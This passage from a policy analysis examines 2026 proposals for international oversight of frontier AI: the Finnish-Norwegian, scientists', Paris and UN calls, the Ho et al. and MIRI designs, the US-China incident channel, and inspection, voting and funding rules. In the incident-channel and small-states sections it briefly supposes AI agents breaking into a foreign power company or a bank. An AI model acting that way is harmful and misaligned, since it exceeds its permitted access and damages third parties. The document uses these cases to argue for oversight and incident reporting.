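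That weakness is the best argument for letting a decision stand by default, or for taking it away from the council altogether. But the worries about staff failure and accountability are also strongest here, because a mistaken finding would stand as firmly as a correct one, so a default rule without an appeal would be hard to defend.

Secure careers and budgets look useful, but there is less evidence for them, and governments can get around them, as they have at the IMF. Uncertainty about who will be judged helps to get an organ created, but it can also make the organ's members too lenient afterwards. An organ doesn't need the tolerance of powerful states to make a finding, but it almost always needs it to make one of those states comply. None of the eleven cases clearly met all six conditions, so nobody has yet seen how a staff that met them all would treat a country like the United States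 or China.

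## Proposals for an international body to oversee frontier AI

In the autumn of 2026, government leaders, scientists and the UN Secretary-General all called for some form of international oversight of frontier AI. A body that judged American and Chinese models would need rules on who gathers the facts, who decides and who can block a decision. The public calls include almost none of these rules, but two designs by researchers give more detail.

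### The calls from September to November

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the first call on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators "sufficient access". Its signatories also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

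Reports differ on how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names, but one is the president of the European Commission and two are Finns, so it covers 20 countries. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* counted each of the 22 names as a state. A day after the launch, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, so either another country had joined or Finland was counted twice. The list stayed open, and by 13 October it included more than 30 countries, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026).

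The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. Most of the countries that did sign have no frontier developer, so they would lose little from strict oversight. Their support does not show whether they would accept a finding against one of their own companies.

According to DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN body similar to the IAEA, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre thought the G7 and G20 might be more focused.

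On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower proposal. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted a body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks, and to keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public. Developers would at first keep such models disconnected from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Even if he is right, a registry could help, since engineers in other industries learn a lot from accident reports.

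President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November after an online meeting. The first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, five of which had already joined the Finnish and Norwegian call. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the first signatories. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

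Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, also signed at the start. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

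At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The call he announced at the close of the summit was only for governments to "begin discussions". His term ends in December, so he will not be in office to follow up. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the organisers wanted common principles that each country could adapt to its own system. They had not planned a treaty or binding rules.

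Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. Libnanews reports that he plans to put AI near the top of the agenda and offer the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The G20 is a useful place to negotiate because it includes the United States and China. But it has no permanent staff, and most small countries have no seat of their own.

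The table compares these proposals, as published or reported, on the points that matter most for who would control the body.

| Proposal | Council | Staff | Inspection rights | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Open, though the body would convene states | Open | Open for the new body | Open |
| Scientists' letter | None reported | None reported, though someone must keep the registry | Independent oversight, without reported details | None reported |
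| Paris call | None reported | None reported | Companies allow some independent testing | None reported |
| Barbados call | Open | Open | Independent evaluation, with powers left open | Open |
| Britain's G20 plans | Existing G20 members | Host governments' officials | None announced | Consensus, by G20 custom |

The vagueness probably helped attract signatures. It also means governments have not yet debated the most important question, which is whether they would let outside inspectors examine a model developed on their territory.

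### Four institutions or one treaty

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, was an early attempt to work out what such bodies might do. Several of the eleven researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and Bengio was another. They described four models:

- a commission that builds expert consensus on AI's risks and benefits, much as the UN's scientific panel now tries to do
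- a governance organisation that sets safety standards, helps countries apply them and might monitor compliance
- a partnership between governments and companies that gives poorer countries access to advanced AI
- a joint project that gives safety researchers computing power and access to leading models

Only the governance organisation would judge countries or companies. The researchers compared it with bodies such as the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but did not settle who would sit on its council or how members would vote. They worried that the joint research project might draw safety researchers away from the leading companies, and that those companies might refuse to share their models.

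In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more specific draft. The institute is an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would be legal but monitored.

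Under a governing council of member states, a technical staff would track advanced chips and check how their owners use them. If a whistleblower reported an undeclared data centre, the staff could compare the report with their chip records, ask the country for an explanation and inspect the site. Governments would handle the political response, which could include sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage of a banned project. The United States and China could each block the arrangement whatever the voting rule, because the agreement would have little effect on frontier AI if either left.

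This draft meets the condition that staff have their own facts very well. It also avoids the objection that the rules were too vague, which helped defeat the Danske finding, because inspectors can count chips more objectively than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. But a limit this low would forbid training any current frontier model, so governments would find it extremely hard politically to accept the inspectors. The governance organisation could start with milder standards, but its staff would then need access to the models themselves and would have to make harder judgements.

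In either design, staff could draft standards and report suspected breaches. The voting rule would determine whether their decisions stood by default, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is worth copying. When one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council reject the request within 12 hours. The accused country cannot vote, so it would need 31 other governments to reject the request. Yet no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared a request in return. An AI body would do better to let its staff start inspections too.

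An international AI agency would need to take care over how it is funded and staffed. Under the UN's current formula for sharing costs, the United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. An AI agency that used this formula would get over two fifths of its income from the two countries it most needed to inspect. A lower cap on each contribution would remove much of this dependence, and the smaller rich countries that signed the September call could afford to make up the difference. Recruitment is harder because many of the best testers come from the companies they would examine and may want to return to them.

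### The direct channel between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit, Trump and Xi made a much smaller start, agreeing to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The U.S. and Chinese governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the Americans called the technology "super intelligence".

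The channel serves a shared interest. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Officials on both sides could send that warning for purely national reasons. But they would have less reason to report a fault that only embarrassed one of their own companies, and no neutral staff would know what they had left out.

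Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need an agreed threshold for warning each other and probably some dedicated technical staff. Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

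The Shenzhen meeting produced some progress, mostly in the form of statements. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application.

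Trump's announcement was still a notable change from September, when he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not "open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could eventually give an international staff common methods, but for now each government still controls what it tells the other.

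### A network of evaluators

Komaitis supports the September call's demands for testing but doubts the need for a central institution. His model is the internet, which separate organisations help run by setting technical standards, allocating addresses and handling security problems. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of these teams formed a forum to share what they learned.

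For AI, he wants many national and regional institutes that use common methods, exchange incident reports and earn accreditation to handle sensitive models. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a language problem that one in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes could also check one another's work, making it less likely that a single agency keeps trusting a bad test. Governments can start without waiting for a treaty.

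But the internet comparison is weakest on access. In 1988 a response team could study the worm on its own computers, whereas an institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated and asks for "pathways to controlled model access". Britain's experience in September suggests that these pathways depend on a promise from the developer's government. A good network could replace much of an agency's technical work, but securing that promise would require something close to a treaty.

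### The American objection and the fear of exclusion

American officials have objections beyond losing a technical lead. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The administration has a fair point about incentives. A council of countries with no frontier developer could impose costs on American companies that those countries' voters would never bear, and foreign inspectors might leak trade secrets or help a rival catch up.

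Smaller states worry that the countries where AI developers are based will settle everything between themselves. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often cannot influence rules that affect them. UA.News (2026) reports that, when asked what should happen if an AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, she said the developer should be held responsible. She also agreed that governments should be able to cut off access to models in an emergency. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not help such a bank. Many countries also lack people to deal with an attack of this kind. According to UN figures reported by Mediafax, rich countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six.

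A body could address both concerns by giving all members a vote on general standards while a small staff, under strict secrecy rules, handled individual models. Small states would have a say in the standards without seeing the models, and American companies would not have to defend a product before a council of their competitors' governments. The United States would still have to agree to the inspections.

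### Where concentration hurts most

The condition that states do not know whom the staff will judge is probably the hardest to meet. In the three-state example under "What national officials on international bodies are there to do", each finding brought every state a benefit of 30 but also brought the developer's home state a loss of 50. If findings were distributed in the same proportions as computing power, which the UN panel's figures put at 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, the United States would lose an average of 7.5 per finding, while China would gain 22.5 and a country with no developers would gain 30.

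These numbers are only illustrative, but with them the United States would break even if the loss to the developer's country from a finding were 40 instead of 50. A body that usually ordered repairs or a short delay, and ordered withdrawal only in the worst cases, would therefore probably be easier for the United States to accept than one that could only ban a model. Compensation could also help, perhaps through easier access to foreign markets for models that pass.

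Getting powerful states to tolerate oversight is nearly as hard, because a few governments can keep inspectors away from most frontier models. Macron suggested in Barbados that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX. A large group of countries could put real pressure on developers this way. This approach would work less well if the United States restricted exports, or if the group's businesses depended too heavily on American models to go without them.

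The concentration of frontier developers in the United States and China also limits an international body's independent access to facts. Within a year or two, governments without frontier developers could hire and fund staff and protect their careers. Those staff could test any model on public sale without American or Chinese permission, but without a right of access, they might never see a model that a company used only internally.
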